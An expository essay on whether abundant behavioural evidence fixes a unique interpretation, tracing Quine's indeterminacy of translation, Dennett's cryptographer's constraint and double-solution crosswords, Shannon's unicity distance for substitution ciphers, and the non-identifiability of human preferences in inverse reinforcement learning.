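# The cryptographer's constraint: whether abundant behavioural data leaves only one good interpretation

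## Interpretation from behaviour: the question and its terms

The cryptographer's constraint is the claim that whoever finds one good decipherment of a long coherent text has, in practice, found the only one. The name comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used it in an exchange of letters with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg. *On the nature of purpose* summarises the exchange. Dennett meant the constraint to cover people as well as ciphers. A person's conduct over a lifetime resembles a very long text, and an account of what that person believes and wants resembles a decipherment of it.

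Suppose an observer had a record of everything a person did and said. Would one account of what the person wants stand out from all the others? Philosophers have argued over versions of this question since the 1960s, mostly by discussing translation. Engineers now face it too when they build machines to act on people's preferences. People are bad at writing their preferences down, but engineers can observe their behaviour and try to infer the preferences from it.

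### Translating without an interpreter

The American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a task he called radical translation. A translator arrives among people whose language no outsider has studied. She has no dictionary or bilingual speaker to help her, so her only evidence is what the speakers say and do and what is happening around them.

Suppose someone utters a short sentence as rain begins to fall (in Quine's own example, a rabbit runs past). The translator guesses that it means "It's raining". She tests the guess by repeating the sentence to speakers as a question in wet and dry weather and noting whether they assent or dissent. She is also guessing which responses count as assent and dissent, and she may have to revise those guesses if the later translation goes badly.

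The translator can use speakers' assent and dissent to translate sentences about what anyone present can see. For the rest, Quine has her cut the recorded sentences into recurring pieces, treat the pieces as words, and pair them with English expressions. The course handout *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017) reproduces his later wording of this procedure. Assent and dissent don't settle these pairings, so she relies on psychology. She avoids translations that would have the speakers believing glaring falsehoods, and grammars too complicated for them to have learned. These aims can conflict, and Quine saw no hope of a formula for weighing odd beliefs against odd grammar. She ends up with a translation manual, a complete scheme that pairs the sentences of one language with those of another.

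Quine thought that two translators working separately might well produce different manuals. Both manuals would lead their users to expect exactly the same behaviour from the speakers, but each would contain translations that the other translator would reject. His thesis is that where rival manuals fit all the behaviour, there is no fact about which of them is right. This is easily mistaken for the claim that foreign meanings are hard to discover, or that finite observers always run out of data, and *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom 1995) is useful for explaining the difference.

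Quine's argument for the indeterminacy of translation rests on his physicalism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. He holds that either the physical facts fix what a sentence means or nothing does, and that the physical facts that bear on meaning are facts about how speakers are disposed to behave. If two translation manuals fit those dispositions equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that once we adopt a theory of nature, the theory fixes the facts about trees, while translation can still vary. That answer works only for someone who already grants that behaviour exhausts the relevant facts. Someone who doesn't will take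 two equally good manuals as a sign that the translator should look somewhere else, perhaps inside the speaker's head.

Quine did not think any of this stopped translators from translating. He judged manuals better or worse by how smoothly conversation and negotiation went with their help.

### From words to beliefs and desires

A translation manual is also, indirectly, a theory of what the speakers think, because a speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence presumably believes what it means. Darmstadter, in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, pointed out that Quine's thesis has awkward consequences for ordinary talk about belief. If one manual translates a sentence as something true and another translates it as something false, their users will credit the same speaker with different beliefs.

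Dennett attributes beliefs and desires without needing the foreign language, using a method of prediction he called the intentional stance and set out in *True Believers* (1981). The predictor decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. The default beliefs are the truths that matter to the agent and that its experience has made available to it. The default desires are familiar ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and anything more unusual needs a special explanation.

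The method takes very little computation. In one of Dennett's examples, an observer overhears a woman on the telephone and learns that the caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and has been asked to pick up some wine. The observer can predict that a car will soon stop on the drive and two people will get out with a bottle. A being that knew only physics could make the same prediction, but it would have to compute every turn and every near-collision on the way.

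An attribution of beliefs and desires can also fit behaviour perfectly and still be worthless. Dennett's example is a lectern, which stays where it would stay if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there. He dismissed this reading because it predicts nothing we did not already know. Whoever proposes it has chosen the beliefs and desires to fit a known result.

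For Dennett, being a believer consists in being reliably predictable in this way, so no hidden fact could decide between two quite different sets of beliefs and desires that predicted a person about equally well. He accepted that this could happen, but thought that radically different and equally good interpretations of a human being were a "practically negligible" prospect. In a footnote, he credited the computer scientist John McCarthy with the comparison to cryptography, where having more ciphertext reduces the chance of two unrelated decipherments.

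Dennett's reservation about irrationality, in the same essay, deserves more attention than the footnote. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward, and Dennett said he was setting aside the knotty problems that irrationality raises. It is not rare for people to deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, and in those cases, he wrote, the method gives no clear and stable verdict on what they believe or want.

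### Ties

The encyclopedia quotes Dennett's later phrase "a tie for first", which describes two competing assignments of meaning that no further evidence could separate. From here on, a "tie" means that two or more incompatible interpretations meet every accepted standard equally well.

Under that definition, interpretations tie only if they are incompatible, so two paraphrases of one translation do not tie. Nor do two scales for measuring the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit can describe the same temperature. The standards also have to be specified, because adding one can break a tie. The philosopher David Lewis, who wrote about interpreting a whole person from the physical facts, held that if someone showed him two radically different interpretations that satisfied all his constraints, he would conclude that he had not yet found all the constraints. This position is coherent,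 but it makes the absence of radical ties hard to refute, since any apparent counterexample becomes a reason to look for another standard.

Three claims about ties are easy to run together.

- **Ties are possible in principle.** Nothing in logic or in the nature of the evidence rules them out. Quine argued for this, and Dennett agreed.
- **Ties occur in practice.** Interpreters at work on real languages and real people run into them. Dennett denied this for radically different interpretations of human beings.
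- **Someone who looks for a tie can find one.** A person who sets out to build a rival interpretation, and is willing to put in the labour, will succeed.

Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. A proof that rival interpretations exist does not show that anyone will ever come across one. Translators seldom come across rival manuals, but this supports Dennett less than it seems to, because hardly anyone tries to make them. Quine remarked that producing a rival to an established manual would require translating the language all over again. A linguist with one working manual has little reason to do that. So interpreters might rarely encounter ties even if ties are easy to construct. Unlike the linguist, a computer program that searches through millions of candidate interpretations constructs alternatives as part of its search.

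### A person who buys cigarettes and wants to quit

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine work out what people want, usually from what they do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates why this is hard with the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Such a person might buy a packet of cigarettes each evening and tell friends, with apparent sincerity, "I want to quit."

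The standard terms are easy to define on this case, and the definitions here follow Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The smoker's *policy* is a full account of what the smoker does in every situation, including situations that have not come up, such as finding the shop shut. Talking to friends is part of it. A *reward function* is a numerical description of what the smoker wants, with a score for each action in each situation. A *planner* is the map from a reward function to a policy, and it holds all of the smoker's rationality, errors and biases. If $R$ is the reward function, $p$ the planner and $\pi$ the policy, then

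$$p(R) = \pi.$$

An observer can at best see $\pi$ and has to infer both the planner and the reward function, which together make a planner-reward pair.

Here is one pair for the smoker, with invented numbers. Smoking scores $10$ at once and $-15$ a day later, so on balance the smoker would be better off without it. But the planner has a bias called hyperbolic discounting, which divides any score $d$ days ahead by $1 + d$. At the counter the sum is $10 - 15/2 = 2.5$, so the smoker buys. For a cigarette ten days away the sum is $10/11 - 15/12$, about $-0.34$, so the smoker sincerely prefers to have quit by then.

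A second pair contains no bias. Smoking adds 10 to the score and subtracts only 5, so buying is the right choice. Saying "I want to quit" also earns a small score because it ends an awkward conversation. The smoker therefore buys and says the same words as under the first pair.

More observation might separate these two pairs. We could offer the smoker the chance to make a binding promise today to go without cigarettes ten days from now. A smoker with the first pair who foresees the temptation should accept, and a smoker with the second should refuse. But a defender of the second pair can reply that accepting such offers also pleases friends, and adjust the scores. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a move of this kind is always available, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy. Whether anyone should take the resulting pairs seriously is a separate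 question, as it was with the lectern.

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, the usual method for this kind of inference, looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that scores well on a given reward function. The method needs an assumption about the planner, usually that people choose what is best for them apart from random slips. A purchase every evening does not look like a random slip, so a program using this assumption will infer that the smoker prefers to smoke. It may predict the next purchase very well and, as Evans and colleagues warned, still miss what the smoker values.

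They built an alternative that allows for temptation and false beliefs. In one test, a simulated agent ended up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts, while theirs gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. That probability is only slightly above even and is based on just three episodes, but the two models inferred different preferences from identical data only because they made different assumptions about planning. When 120 people rated explanations for such behaviour, they also favoured temptation, rating giving in to it or avoiding it highest, although they had first seen two episodes that suggested the agent liked the café.

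The problem persists. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), observing an agent that discounts as the smoker does will not reveal enough about its reward function to identify its best policy. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe the assumption of near-optimal behaviour as a big limitation because people are often still learning how to get what they want.

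### Reading and acting

A scholar with two equally good readings of an old inscription can print both. The readings agree on every surviving line, and choosing between them doesn't alter the inscription or much else. In some uses of inverse reinforcement learning, the choice between interpretations matters almost as little. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) distinguishes between inferring preferences to copy an expert's behaviour and inferring them to learn what the person really prefers. For example, a machine that only copies the smoker buys a packet every evening whichever pair it has inferred.

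But people often want a machine for something other than copying. Armstrong and Mindermann list three reasons to learn a reward function instead: the machine must do better than the person, work in new surroundings, or be open to inspection. In the first two cases, the machine has to go beyond the recorded behaviour, where interpretations that fit the record equally well can recommend different actions. For example, if a smoker simply likes smoking, a household assistant in charge of the shopping should find a cheaper supplier and reorder before the packets run out. If the smoker is trying and failing to resist temptation, the assistant should cancel the order. Both accounts fit everything the smoker has done. Quine's suggestion that there may be no fact about which account is right doesn't help, because the assistant must still either place the order or cancel it.

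The usual measure of the damage is *regret*, the difference between how well things could have gone by the person's true reward function and how well they went under the machine's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine that infers a reward function without assuming anything about the planner, and then acts on it, risks regret close to the maximum. This result describes the worst case when interpretations fit the behaviour equally well. Such ties are possible in principle, but the result doesn't establish how often a machine watching real people would face one.

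## The crossword with two solutions

Dennett's reason for thinking that ties between interpretations are rare comes from a small crossword he composed, which he used in essays and again in his book *Intuition Pumps* (2013). The crossword has two solutions, and each fills every square with words that fit their clues, so a solver who finishes one has no reason to suspect the other. Two solvers with different answers couldn't settle who is right by checking the grid and the clues, or by asking Dennett, because he intended both solutions.

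An ordinary crossword has only one solution. *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013) reproduces a passage in which Dennett calls this "the immensely probable result of very powerful constraints", not a "metaphysical necessity".

In a crossword, the constraints are the crossing words. Crossword Fiend's *The Variable Crossword* gives some clues that fit two words one letter apart. For example, "Collapse" fits both FAIL and FALL, and "Almost certainly biased" fits both JEALOUS and ZEALOUS. A solver stuck between FAIL and FALL looks at the word that crosses the third square. To keep both answers possible, the composer must write a clue for that crossing word that also fits two answers, one with an I in that square and one with an L. If the two solutions must differ in every square, the composer faces this problem at every square.

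JWords (2024), in *Fully Schrödinger'd Cryptic*, published a five-by-five puzzle in which every clue has two answers, and called the feat "possible, just very difficult". In December 2024 Kory Mathewson, who was using the task to test AI models, publicly challenged people to make a five-by-five grid with no black squares, two solutions with no word in common, and clues that work for both. No model he had tried could do it then. *Fully Schrödinger crosswords* (2025) responded within weeks, with clues such as "Remove the outer layer of, perhaps", "Feature of liturgy, often" and "It's vacuous, in a sense". Qualifiers like these make room for a second solution by making the clues vaguer, but then neither solution fits as tightly as the single solution of a strict crossword, so the two are equally good only by a lower standard.

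If a simple crossword with two solutions is hard to make, Dennett then asked, how hard would it be to take everything people have said in all languages and come up with two equally good versions of Google Translate that disagreed? He thought people are even more tightly constrained, because they have bodies entangled with the world and an evolutionary and personal history.

### The letters to Rosenberg

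The Google Translate comparison comes from Dennett's letters to Alex Rosenberg, in which they argued about whether purposes are real. Rosenberg held that natural selection explains everything that talk of purposes seems to explain, so science should do without such talk. He said that anyone who wanted to keep it had to show how reasons turn into causes.

Dennett replied that most reasons in nature never become causes in that sense. Bears have a good reason to hibernate, but they don't represent it to themselves, and natural selection produced the behaviour without representing it either. Humans put reasons into words, and on Dennett's view these representations, rather than the reasons themselves, affect what people do.

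The cryptographer's constraint supports that last step. Suppose a mother tells her son to take an umbrella because it is going to rain, and he takes one. Her reason explains his action only if her sentence means the same to both of them. If it had a dozen equally good readings, he would have acted on the one she intended only by luck. Dennett answers that a sentence in a language with a long history of use has, for practical purposes, one reading. A newly coined word has no single reading at first, but its meaning settles as people use it.

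Rosenberg could grant all this and keep his position. He might say that mother and son agree about the sentence, but that their brains still do all the causing, whether or not anyone describes those brains as carrying meanings. The constraint makes meanings stable enough to use in explanations. Dennett was content to call such everyday ways of seeing ourselves "perfectly real illusions". That will satisfy readers who think something is real if it is reliably useful.

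### Quine's different explanation

Dennett took from Quine the claim that there are no "real meanings" in the head for a translator to match with words, but the cryptographic argument came from elsewhere. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) agreed that indeterminacy is "unlikely to obtrude in practice", even in radical translation, but his explanation there does not use ciphers. The translator assumes that the speakers think as she does until she finds evidence otherwise, and she reads her own categories and sentence patterns into their language wherever their behaviour permits. Quine concluded that she "is bound to impose about as much as" she discovers.

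If Dennett is right, a second good manual almost never exists, and a translator looking for one would fail. If Quine is right, there may be many good manuals, and translators settle on similar ones because they start with similar habits. Two English-speaking linguists who produced matching manuals would therefore be no evidence for Dennett over Quine. A better test would use translators who had different starting habits or were trying to disagree. Evans and colleagues' comparison of two programs on the donut shop and the café was a small test of this kind, and the programs gave different answers.

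The cipher argument is John McCarthy's, and Dennett credited him with it in 1981. In what appears to be a draft of a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) complained that philosophers' examples of artefacts with two interpretations are misleading, because such cases are rare and arise only from some symmetry in the problem. He cited Claude Shannon's finding that a second solution to a cryptogram is extremely improbable when the key is much shorter than the information in the message. He wrote that a chemistry book that could also be read as a novel in another language is about as likely as a philosopher dying because all the air molecules happened to rush away from his nose. He expected any reasonably elaborate robot to have only one interpretation too.

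McCarthy also knew of exceptions, and gave Dennett two short ones as puzzles. They use the simplest kind of cipher, in which each letter stands for some other letter throughout the message. One of the messages reads "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is dead, he said nothing"), and McCarthy left Dennett to find the other reading. One solution is to replace the M, which occurs only once, with an F, which doesn't occur at all. "Mort" then becomes "fort", and the prisoner is strong instead of dead. McCarthy allowed for cases in which everything except some minor detail is determined. This is such a case if we count letters, since only one differs, but that letter makes an important difference to the meaning.

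### Election day, 1996

The best-known double crossword also has a small ambiguity at the point readers cared about most. The *New York Times* printed it on 5 November 1996, the day of the American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. Its composer, the mathematician Jeremiah Farrell, put a clue near the middle for the lead story in the next day's newspaper. The answer filled two entries. The first could be either CLINTON or BOBDOLE, and the second was ELECTED.

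Both names have seven letters, and they differ at every position. All seven crossing words therefore had to be double.

| Letter | Crossing clue | With CLINTON | With BOBDOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or B | Black Halloween animal | CAT | BAT |
| L or O | French 101 word | LUI | OUI |
| I or B | Provider of support, for short | IRA (a pension account) | BRA |
| N or D | Sewing shop purchase | YARN | YARD |
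| T or O | Short writings | BITS | BIOS |
| O or L | Trumpet | BOAST | BLAST |
| N or E | Much-debated political inits. | NRA | ERA |

Considered separately, the seven crossing clues allow $2^7 = 128$ strings of letters, but only two of them name a candidate. A solver who was sure of CAT was therefore committed to CLINTON, which settled the other six crossing words. The two solutions differ only in those seven squares of the 15-by-15 grid.

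The tie also ended quickly. Once Clinton had won, only his name fitted the clue about the next day's paper. Dennett expected most threatened ties to end in a similar way, although no new fact will settle his own crossword. When two readings of a person seem equally good, he wrote, more facts about behaviour decide between them, and these are "shallow" facts of the kind the interpreter was already using.

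A new fact may also settle one ambiguity without settling the others. Mar's *Copenhagen interpretation*, a crossword for *Physics Today*, has several shaded squares that can each hold either of two letters. One clue fixes the letter in a circled square but leaves the other shaded squares open.

### Why crossings matter

Local ambiguities survive more easily where fewer words cross. The Nation's *Fairly Unique?* explains that in American crosswords every letter belongs to two words, so composers can safely use clues with several possible answers. In the cryptic crosswords popular in Britain, up to half of a word's letters may belong to that word alone. In *Those Cryptic British Crosswords*, written in the early 1980s, William Sunners described an argument with Will Shortz, who later edited the *Times* crossword and printed Farrell's puzzle. Sunners thought the many black squares in British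 grids sometimes let solvers write different correct answers in the same place. Shortz insisted that British clues were too exact for that, and Sunners then built a puzzle with two solutions.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose each clue in a five-by-five grid fits ten words besides the intended one, and suppose that two letters picked at random from English text match about one time in fifteen. A grid with no black squares has ten words and 25 crossings. There are $10^{10}$ ways to choose an unintended answer for every clue, and a choice gives a second solution only if its words match at all 25 crossings. The expected number of accidental second solutions is then

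$$\frac{10^{10}}{15^{25}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-20}.$$

If we black out four squares, three words run across and three run down, and they meet at nine squares. The expected number of second solutions rises to $10^6/15^9$, or about 1 in 38,000. Vaguer clues also raise it. In the full grid, if each clue fitted about 870 words instead of ten, we should expect roughly one second solution. The letters of real words are not independent, so these numbers are meaningful only as rough sizes. But they show that uniqueness depends on how many acceptable readings each piece has and in how many places the pieces have to agree.

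### The argument in steps

Dennett's argument can now be set out as a list.

1. A text can have two solutions that meet every standard equally well, and in that case no further fact makes one of them correct.
2. It is hard to compose even a small crossword with two such solutions.
3. If such texts are hard to compose on purpose, they almost never come about by accident.
4. The whole of human speech, like the whole conduct of a person, is far larger than a crossword, and its parts constrain each other in far more places.
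5. Therefore, a second interpretation as good as the first almost never exists, and whoever finds one good interpretation has, in practice, found the only one.

Premise 3 is the weakest. How hard something is to make depends partly on the maker and the tools, so Mathewson's failures with the models of 2024 are weak evidence of how many double crosswords there are. Some things that are hard to construct are very common. Transcendental numbers, which solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, are an example. Nobody had a proven one until Joseph Liouville produced it in 1844. Thirty years later, Georg Cantor's work showed that almost all numbers are transcendental.

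A count like the one for the five-by-five grid supports the conclusion better than the composer's effort does, and Shannon developed a rigorous version of it for ciphers. But the figures it requires are very hard to get for a person, though easy for a crossword. Nobody knows how many readings of a single action an interpreter should accept, or how many of the person's other actions bear on each reading.

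The count also covers only second solutions that arise by chance. Someone may instead derive a rival from the first solution by a rule that makes it fit every crossing at once. McCarthy had this kind of symmetry in mind when he described the exceptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's rival accounts of an agent also come from a rule, which supplies a planner to suit any reward function. The rarity of accidental double crosswords is no evidence against rivals of this kind, so an objection to them needs other grounds.

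Premise 4 has its own difficulty because it treats speech and conduct alike. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that sentences have separately meaningful parts and claimed that thoughts do not. He concluded that linguistic meaning might be determinate even if thought is not, and that Quine's thesis about translation has "almost nothing to do with any serious interest of Dennett's". A word turns up in thousands of sentences, so a translator who gets it wrong in one will run into trouble in others, as a crossword solver does with a wrong letter. If beliefs and desires don't divide into recurring parts, an interpreter of minds has fewer crossings to check. Dennett could reply that bodies and personal histories supply other crossings, though he didn't estimate how many interpretations these would rule out.

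### How common did Dennett think ties were?

In *Intuition Pumps*, Dennett called indeterminacy "a vanishingly small worry" and said that interpretation almost always arrives at a single reading in the limit. In a 2018 reply to the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, however, he wrote that "a tie for first" is always possible. He added that one interpretation sometimes does turn out to be substantially better, but warned "don't count on it", in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

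The first part of the remark is consistent with the crossword argument, which was always about practice and left ties possible in principle. "Don't count on it" is harder to reconcile with what he said in 2013, when he expected further behaviour to break nearly every threatened tie. Perhaps he meant that an interpreter who already has two good readings may have to stop before finding the deciding fact. That would make the passages consistent, but it would also make the maxim less useful, because a guarantee that holds in the limit is little help to anyone who has to act on an interpretation now.

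Ruth Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, had already complained that Dennett "seems to vacillate on the ubiquity of indeterminacy". Her evidence was a 1990 paper in which he reported Quine as claiming that there *may* be no deeper facts to settle what someone believes or wants. In a footnote to the same sentence, he said that he himself had argued at length that there *are* none. Millikan asked him which he meant, and allowed that the question might have no determinate answer.

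Dennett can reply that there are never any deeper facts, but also that ties are rare, because shallow facts nearly always suffice. This doesn't answer another of Millikan's points. Quine's thesis, as she read it, is that translation is *always* radically indeterminate, and if his reasons are good, they support nothing weaker. So Dennett can't adopt Quine's reasons and simply add that the problem seldom arises. He needs a separate argument that ties are rare, and it has to come from the crossword.

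Millikan expected indeterminacy to be local. She held that when we say what a creature believes or wants, we are making a best guess about what natural selection or learning designed it to do. The history of that design is a fact even where the evidence for it has disappeared. She thought this history may leave some contents vague but will not leave two complete and conflicting readings of a whole mind. Dennett granted in *Intuition Pumps* that she was right about how unlikely such a pair is, but he denied that history or anything else would supply a deeper fact to decide between the two readings if they did exist. On either view, two interpreters could agree about almost everything a person believes and wants and still have a disagreement the size of the one in Farrell's grid.

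## The substitution cipher and the amount of text that fixes its key

For ciphers, unlike people, we can get every figure needed to count rival readings. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, counted them in a confidential report in 1945. Diffie (2015) points out that Shannon worked on ciphers first and developed his general theory of information afterwards. The published version of the report, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), contains the finding that McCarthy cited to Dennett.

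### What the analyst knows

In Shannon's model, a sender picks one of a set of possible keys, uses it to turn a message into ciphertext, and sends the ciphertext over a channel that an enemy can tap. In a simple substitution cipher, the key is a reordering of the alphabet that gives each letter a fixed substitute, so there are $26!$ possible keys, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$.

The enemy's analyst has the ciphertext, the full list of keys and unlimited time. She also knows the language well enough to judge how probable any message is, but she doesn't know which key the sender chose. She can try every key and work out how probable each resulting message is given the ciphertext. The solution is unique when one message has a probability close to one.

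Analysts often don't know what kind of cipher they are facing. Shannon treated the kind of cipher as the first part of the key, which lengthens the list of possible keys but leaves the method unchanged. He had no similar solution for an analyst who intercepts a message between Martian invaders. She couldn't judge which messages were probable, so any probabilities she assigned would mean very little. For ordinary languages, rough estimates of these probabilities are enough, because only extreme errors change the result much.

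### Counting the wrong keys

The *key entropy*, $H(K)$, measures in bits how uncertain the analyst is about the key before she sees any ciphertext. When all keys are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys, or roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the key. For simple substitution it is $\log_2(26!)$, about 88.4 bits.

The *redundancy* of a language, $D$, is how many fewer bits a letter carries in that language than in random text. A letter drawn at random from 26 carries $\log_2 26$, or about 4.7 bits. A letter of English carries much less, because its neighbours make it partly predictable. U nearly always follows Q, for example, and readers can restore most missing vowels. A common estimate for long passages is 1.5 bits per letter, which makes $D$ about 3.2.

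Now take a ciphertext of $n$ letters. There are $2^{4.7n}$ strings of that length, and about $2^{1.5n}$ of them are sensible English. A string picked at random therefore makes sense with probability $2^{-3.2n}$, or in general $2^{-nD}$. Suppose that deciphering with a wrong key is like picking a string at random. The expected number of wrong keys that still give sensible text is then the number of keys times this probability:

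$$2^{H(K)} \times 2^{-nD} = 2^{H(K)-nD}.$$

Each additional letter divides this number by $2^{3.2}$, or about nine. It falls to one when

$$n = \frac{H(K)}{D},$$

the length that Shannon called the *unicity distance*. For simple substitution in English this is $88.4/3.2$, or about 28 letters.

Lin (2024) reached the same formula in *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective* by treating encryption as a noisy channel. The short derivation above depends on several simplifications, some of which Pommerening lists in *Theoretical Security*. One is that all meaningful texts of a given length are equally probable, which is clearly false for short texts. The assumption about wrong keys matters most here, because the count is far too low if a wrong key tends to produce sensible text.

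Shannon also explained the result without formulas. Redundancy imposes conditions that a message must meet, like the crossings in a crossword. Many keys are possible at first, but these conditions rule out more of them as more letters come in.

### Ten letters and fifty

With 10 letters of ciphertext, the formula gives $2^{88.4-32}$, or about $10^{17}$ wrong keys that yield sensible text. Many of these keys must give the same reading, because there are only about $10^{14}$ strings of 10 letters. If the message contains eight different letters, the other 18 letters of the alphabet never occur, and the key's substitutes for them make no difference. Each reading then comes from $18!$ keys, or about $6 \times 10^{15}$, so the $10^{17}$ keys give only about 15 different readings.

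Fifteen readings is probably too few, because English is less constrained over 10 letters than over a long passage. Shannon's own estimate of redundancy, which covered patterns over about eight letters, was only 2.3 bits per letter. That figure gives several thousand readings. He reported that with eight letters of ciphertext, about an eighth of all reasonable sequences of that length would fit, and that even with 15 letters, quite a number would usually fit.

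With 50 letters, the expected number of wrong keys is about $3 \times 10^{-22}$ if the redundancy is 3.2 bits, and about one in a hundred million if it is 2.3, so the choice of estimate hardly matters at this length. Strictly, the key still isn't unique. If eight letters of the alphabet don't appear in the message, $8! = 40{,}320$ keys decipher it equally well. But they all give the same reading of this message, and the differences between them would matter only if a later message used one of the missing letters.

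The figure of 28 is less secure than it looks. With Shannon's lower redundancy, the formula gives 38 letters, yet experiments put the changeover between 20 and 30. With 20 letters it was usually easy to find several solutions, and with 30 there was nearly always one. Unused letters account for the difference. A message of 27 letters typically contains about 14 different ones, so it uses only about 60 of the key's 88 bits, and $60/2.3$ is about 26. Shannon made a correction of this kind and got 27. The usual calculation gets almost the same answer from a larger key and a larger redundancy. (Shannon's summary obscures this by giving $\log_{10}(26!)$ as about 20, when it should be about 27.)

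The formula is also unreliable for ciphers with very few keys. Shannon tested a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. By the formula, about two letters ($\log_2 26 / 2.3$) should be enough to fix the key. His test message started at a random point in a book, in the middle of the word "increases", so it began CREAS. After three letters, the most probable reading was PER, at 44 per cent, and the true reading, CRE, was at 11 per cent. After four letters, PERN was still ahead of CREA, by 63 per cent to 37. The fifth letter ruled out PERNF and left CREAS as the only reading. Redundancy takes a few letters to build up, and Douglas Stinson warns in his textbook *Cryptography* that the estimate may be inaccurate for short texts.

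An analyst who stopped at four letters would have had a good reading, the best available, but it would have been wrong. The cryptographer's constraint therefore applies only once the text is well past the unicity distance. Before that point, a good reading may not be the only one.

Some messages slightly longer than the unicity distance still have more than one solution. McCarthy's 30-letter message about the prisoner can be read as saying either that he is dead or that he is strong. The unicity distance is an average, and a wrong guess about a letter that occurs only once in a message can show up in only one place. An analyst who has found one solution also can't rule out another unless her method would have found it. Ravi (2008) describes a solver for substitution ciphers that is guaranteed not to overlook any key, and uses it to plot how the remaining uncertainty falls as the text gets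 longer.

### Freedom that grows with the text

People have often claimed to find hidden messages in famous texts. Shannon mentions the ciphers supposed to show that Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare. In such cases the method is often so complicated, or the text so short, that the analyst may have "read a solution" into it. Shannon's rule was to trust a solution if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, and otherwise to be highly suspicious.

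To apply the rule, we have to count every liberty the analyst takes as part of the key. Suppose she uses a simple substitution but also lets herself rearrange the letters in each block of 20. A block has $20!$ arrangements, which is 61 bits, or about 3 bits per letter. Each new letter adds 3.2 bits of redundancy but also 3 bits of freedom, so very little redundancy is left to eliminate wrong readings. She would need hundreds of letters instead of 28, and with slightly more freedom, no amount of text would be enough.

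A key that grows with the message can therefore still have a unique solution if it adds uncertainty more slowly than the message's redundancy removes it. In a running-key cipher, the sender adds the letters of the message to those of a second text, such as a passage from a book. The key is as long as the message, but if it is in English, it adds only about 1.5 bits of uncertainty per letter. Shannon noted that analysts can usually solve these ciphers uniquely.

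The *one-time pad* uses a random key instead. The sender moves each letter of the message along the alphabet by its own random amount and never uses those amounts again. Shannon called this the Vernam system, after the engineer Gilbert Vernam. The key now grows by 4.7 bits per letter, and the exponent in the formula becomes

$$H(K) - nD = 4.7n - 3.2n = 1.5n.$$

The expected number of sensible wrong readings is $2^{1.5n}$, roughly the number of sensible English texts of that length, so all of those texts remain possible. Suppose the ciphertext is QXLMRB. With the letters numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, the key QESMPR deciphers it as ATTACK and NTGIEY deciphers it as DEFEND. Every other six-letter string also has a key that produces it, and all the keys are equally likely.

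Shannon proved that intercepting a ciphertext encrypted with a one-time pad doesn't change the probabilities an analyst should assign to the possible messages. She may have good reason to expect an attack, but she had that reason before the interception. More ciphertext doesn't help, because each new letter is encrypted with a new piece of key. The planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a counterpart of this kind of key, because it can turn any reward function into the observed policy.

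### Keys that no text can separate

Uniqueness can also fail with a very small key. For example, a log might record a walker's turns through a town as L or R. Left and right turns are equally common, and nine times out of ten the walker turns the same way as last time. The sender either leaves the letters alone or swaps them throughout, so there are two keys and $H(K)$ is 1 bit. The log has a redundancy of about 0.53 bits per letter, so the formula gives a unicity distance of about two letters.

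No length of text is enough to fix the key. Swapping the letters turns any log into an equally probable one, because long runs of left turns are as common as long runs of right turns. An analyst with a million letters can tell where the walker changed direction, but not which way the walker went first. The formula fails because the wrong key always produces a sensible log instead of random text.

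Shannon gave the general condition. If enciphering a message with one key and deciphering it with another always gives a result exactly as probable as the original message, for every pair of keys, then ciphertext alone never makes one key more probable than another. He described this as the redundancy lining up with "the grain of the key". Outside evidence can easily break such a symmetry. For example, a witness who saw the walker make one left turn could determine the direction of every other turn in the log.

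A large amount of text can decide between two readings when a small amount cannot, but only if the readings differ somewhere in how well they fit. Shannon considered a two-letter language in which each letter is independent of the others, and the same two keys. If one letter has a frequency of 1/3 and the other 2/3, each letter of ciphertext gives the analyst about a third of a bit on average in favour of the true key, so after 30 letters the odds are typically about a thousand to one. If the frequencies are 49 and 51 per cent, she needs nearly 9,000 letters to reach the same odds. If both are exactly 50 per cent, the symmetry is exact and no amount of text favours either key.

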